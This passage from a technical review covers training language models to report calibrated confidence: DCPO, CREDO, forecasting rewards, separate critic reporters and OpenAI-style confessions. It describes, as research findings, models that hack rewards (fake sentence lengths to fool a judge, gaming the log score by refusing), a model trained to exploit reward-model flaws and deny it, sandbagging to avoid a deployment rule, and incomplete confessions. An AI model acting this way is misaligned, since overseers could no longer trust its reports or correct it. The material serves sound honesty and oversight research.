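| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched the 60.4% accuracy that the GRPO model reached when it was not asked for its confidence. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, but RLCR had already achieved most of that reduction. DCPO's main advantage over RLCR here was accuracy.

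Using only the group average as the target raised ECE to 0.209, even though the optimal report under that target is closer to the belief. ECE rose most on the hard AIME25 problems, from 0.130 to 0.433. On the easier MATH-500, the group average did slightly better. The mixed target may do better on hard problems because it pulls reports below the belief when the belief is under one half, which would offset overconfidence.

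### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues separate the rewards because, they claim, the gradients conflict, but in their proof they ignore the rise in accuracy that training brings. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states an average confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong. Its overall average is 0.82, which is 0.22 too high. If training raises its accuracy to 70% without changing those two averages, its overall average rises to 0.84. Ma and colleagues count that rise as harm, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk to 0.14.

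Experiments also don't show that combining the answer and confidence rewards always lowers accuracy. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) also gave the answer and the confidence separate rewards, but used the Brier score for the confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method was about as accurate as RLCR, which combines the rewards, both on MATH-500 (75.1% against 75.0%) and on three years of AIME problems (9.5% against 9.4%). Its ECE was lower than RLCR's on MATH-500 (0.032 against 0.043) but higher on AIME (0.126 against 0.092).

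*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did find a drawback in a rerun with Qwen3-8B. It trained separate models on mathematics and code, with three random seeds for each method.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Code: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

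DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, but this time it was worse calibrated. Separating the rewards can therefore protect accuracy in some set-ups, but not because accuracy and calibration always conflict. Pavlenko and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and used different models and problems, any of which could explain why they saw no loss of accuracy.

Training confidence separately has a clearer benefit when the confidence score is unbounded, as the log score is. When the log score was part of one combined reward, Pavlenko and colleagues' model often learned to exploit it by refusing to answer and reporting extremely low confidence. With the log score applied only to the confidence tokens, the same model reached 76.7% accuracy on MATH-500 and an ECE of 0.03.

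Their method also compares reports on right answers only with each other, and likewise for wrong answers. This reduces noise, since a confidence of 0.8 earns −0.04 after a right answer and −0.64 after a wrong one. The outcome is already settled when the model writes its confidence, so subtracting an average for that outcome shouldn't change the best report. But each report is included in its own average, which shrinks the training signal most for the rarer outcome and cancels it completely if only one answer in the group has that outcome. The effect is similar to giving the more common outcome extra weight. In groups of 32, the size they used, a belief of 0.9 would become a report of about 0.93. Leaving each report out of its own average would remove the shift.

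### Reading confidence from two tokens

Models tend to report the same few confidence values, and DCPO doesn't fix this. In Fan and colleagues' code tests, the DCPO model's reported confidence provided only 10 different thresholds for deciding which answers to accept.

The alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens solely for reporting confidence. After the model writes its answer and a short analysis of its uncertainty, it computes the probability of each reserved token coming next. Its confidence is the first token's share of their combined probability. Training directly reduces the squared error of this share, as in supervised learning, while reinforcement learning trains the text. With CREDO, the same code tests yielded 932 confidence thresholds.

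CREDO keeps DCPO's half-and-half target. With a squared error, this gives honest reports if all of a model's answers to a question are equally likely to be right. Otherwise it pulls them together. If m is the belief in one answer and q is the model's success rate on the question, Fan and colleagues' formula gives an optimal report, for groups of eight, of about

0.56m + 0.44q.

An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right, on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, should therefore get a confidence of 0.77. In practice, CREDO was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 in one mathematics run, where its accuracy was 75.3%.

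### Forecasting events that happen once

Eight answers to a mathematics problem can be averaged, but a football game has only one result. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning at different moments of American football games. Rewarding the model against each game's result failed. They attribute this to the noise in a single outcome and the damage that this training did to the model's written reasoning.

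They changed the training target from the game's result to the share of past games that teams won from a similar state of play. The model then scores best by reporting that share, and the target no longer jumps between 0 and 1. They also excluded the reasoning from the gradient, either by having the model forecast directly, without reasoning first, or by masking the reasoning tokens. When it forecast directly, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general model that had no special training.

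Its Brier score, however, only equalled that of the general model and of a simple statistical table, while the market scored slightly better. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to live information that the others lacked. Their reward couldn't have taught the model to use such information. Suppose teams in a given game situation won 70% of past games, but an injury to the quarterback lowers the chance to 55%. If the table doesn't record injuries, the reward is highest for a report of 0.70 whether or not the quarterback is injured. The method also needs many comparable past cases, which a forecaster of elections or wars doesn't have.

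Training on single outcomes can work, because with a proper score the noise in individual outcomes averages out over enough questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on real-world questions by applying proper scores to what happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did the same with 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best forecaster, an average of seven trained models, had a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than those of much larger models.

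### A second model for confidence

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train another network to predict whether its answers are right. The option that takes the least compute is a small probe whose inputs are numbers the answering model has already computed. A full second model takes more compute because it also has to process every response.

The second network's performance depends heavily on its inputs. Ma and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the probabilities of the most likely tokens in each response. Its average ECE was 0.271, better than that of the GRPO model's own stated confidence but far worse than DCPO's. Its AUROC was only 0.575, compared with 0.749 for the probability of the whole response. The network received only token probabilities, not internal activations, so the test can't establish Ma and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning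 had distorted the model's internal representation.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) give the reporter access to the first model's weights without letting it change the answers. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, then on while the model reviews its response and marks it as a pass or a fail.

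They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One such flaw was giving higher scores to responses that included population figures after country names.

| Reviewer | Bad responses caught | Good responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
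| The same model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama had never learned about the invented flaws, so it could judge only by what looked odd in the text. It also had no training as a reviewer, so the gap of 50 percentage points overstates the value of inside information. Access to the exact activations behind an answer may not be the main advantage. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on only after the response, so that it read those activations unaltered, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. These results are for pass-or-fail verdicts, which don't test calibration.

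Lovén and colleagues add a second reporter to avoid the conflict they describe between honest reports and full autonomy. An actor chooses the most useful action, and a critic reports that action's chance of success to the overseer. The critic's only reward is the Brier score, so it gains nothing from approval and does best by reporting the probability it believes. The system gives up autonomy on tasks whose chance of success is below the overseer's threshold for approval.

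This result assumes that the critic knows everything the actor knows about the chance of success. If it doesn't, small errors in its reports can harm safety more than calibration. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the approval threshold is 0.8, and the critic's reports are equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The overseer then wrongly approves 2.5% of all tasks, while the Brier score worsens by only 0.0025. Halving the critic's error halves the wrong approvals but cuts the increase in the Brier score by three quarters. A critic can therefore have an excellent Brier score and still cause the overseer to approve many tasks just below the threshold.

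The result also takes the actor's choices as given. If the actor is still trained to win approval, it may learn to produce work that the critic overrates.

### Scoring every step of a long task

An agent working through a long task may need to report more than once, since a failed test or a useful search result changes its chance of success. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, have the agent report, at each step t, the probability r_t that the task will eventually succeed. Their score for the whole run is

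Σ_t w_t S(r_t, y),

where y is the final outcome, S is a strictly proper score and the w_t are positive weights. If the weights are fixed in advance, honesty at every step is the only optimum. Scoring the average report is weaker, because an agent that reports 0.9 and then 0.3 gets the same score as one that reports 0.6 twice. A supervisor who wants to stop a failing run needs to know which of these happened.

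The default weights favour early steps and add up to 1 over each run, so a step's weight depends on the run's final length, which can break the guarantee. Suppose successful runs take three steps and failed ones nine. The first report then has a weight of 0.5 in a success and 0.2 in a failure. This acts as a class weight of 2.5, so a model that believes its chance of success is 0.5 scores best by reporting 0.71. Giving each step number the same weight in every run avoids this.

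Runs that hit a step limit have no final outcome. Raghu and colleagues' exact solution estimates the chance of success from the stopping point and averages the scores for success and failure, weighted by that chance. Their other solution, which takes less compute, counts the run as a failure. If 80% of runs would eventually succeed but the limit cuts off an eighth of those, the second solution gives the best average score to a report of 0.7 instead of 0.8.

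Raghu and colleagues designed the score for evaluation. A developer who used it in training would have to use it to train only the confidence report, not the agent's actions, because an agent can also earn a high score by making sure it fails and predicting that it will fail.

### Confessions

The same separation can apply to reports about behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, writes a second output after its answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward it gained by cheating.

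On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

Confessions are not scored with a proper scoring rule, because training uses no record of what the model did. Honesty is optimal only if an honest confession convinces the judge more often than a false one. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that it usually will. A model may find a hard programming problem nearly impossible to solve, but if it cheated on the tests, it can easily point to the line where it did so, and the judge can easily check that line.

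In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's true length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, in which the model reported whether it had followed the instructions. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

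In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly turned vague doubts into clear admissions. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. They also warn that a model might answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but leave out others.

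### Shared weights, outdated reporters and new tasks

A gradient mask separates the rewards, but the same weights still produce the answer and the confidence report, so changing how a model writes its confidence can change how it solves problems. Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the Brier score with the log score on the confidence tokens alone and kept the answer reward the same. After 512 training steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 69.7% with the log score and 75.1% with the Brier score, and the log-score model caught up only with longer training.

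The influence can also help. In single runs of CREDO on mathematics, leaving out the written analysis of uncertainty lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%. Barak and colleagues consider shared weights an advantage for confessions, because the model can draw on the internal activations behind its answer. They have not yet tested how much this improves the confessions.

A fully separate reporter avoids interference but goes out of date as the answering model changes. If the answering model improves from 60% to 75% on some kind of question and the reporter still outputs 0.6, every such report is 0.15 too low. Ma and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained confidence off-policy, on responses that the current model hadn't produced. ECE was 0.223 instead of 0.128. Retraining the reporter after each update keeps it current but takes more compute. Some of the training examples may be reusable,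 since Dietz and colleagues' adapter did equally well when its examples came from the ordinary Llama.

Even a current reporter with the right incentive may be miscalibrated on unfamiliar tasks, because a proper score favours honest reports only on the kinds of cases it was applied to. Fan and colleagues tested their mathematics models on code and their code models on mathematics. On code, RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.075 after training on code and 0.228 after training on mathematics. DCPO's was 0.153 after training on code and 0.330 after training on mathematics. On mathematics, ECE hardly changed when the models were trained on code instead. Good calibration on one new subject is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.
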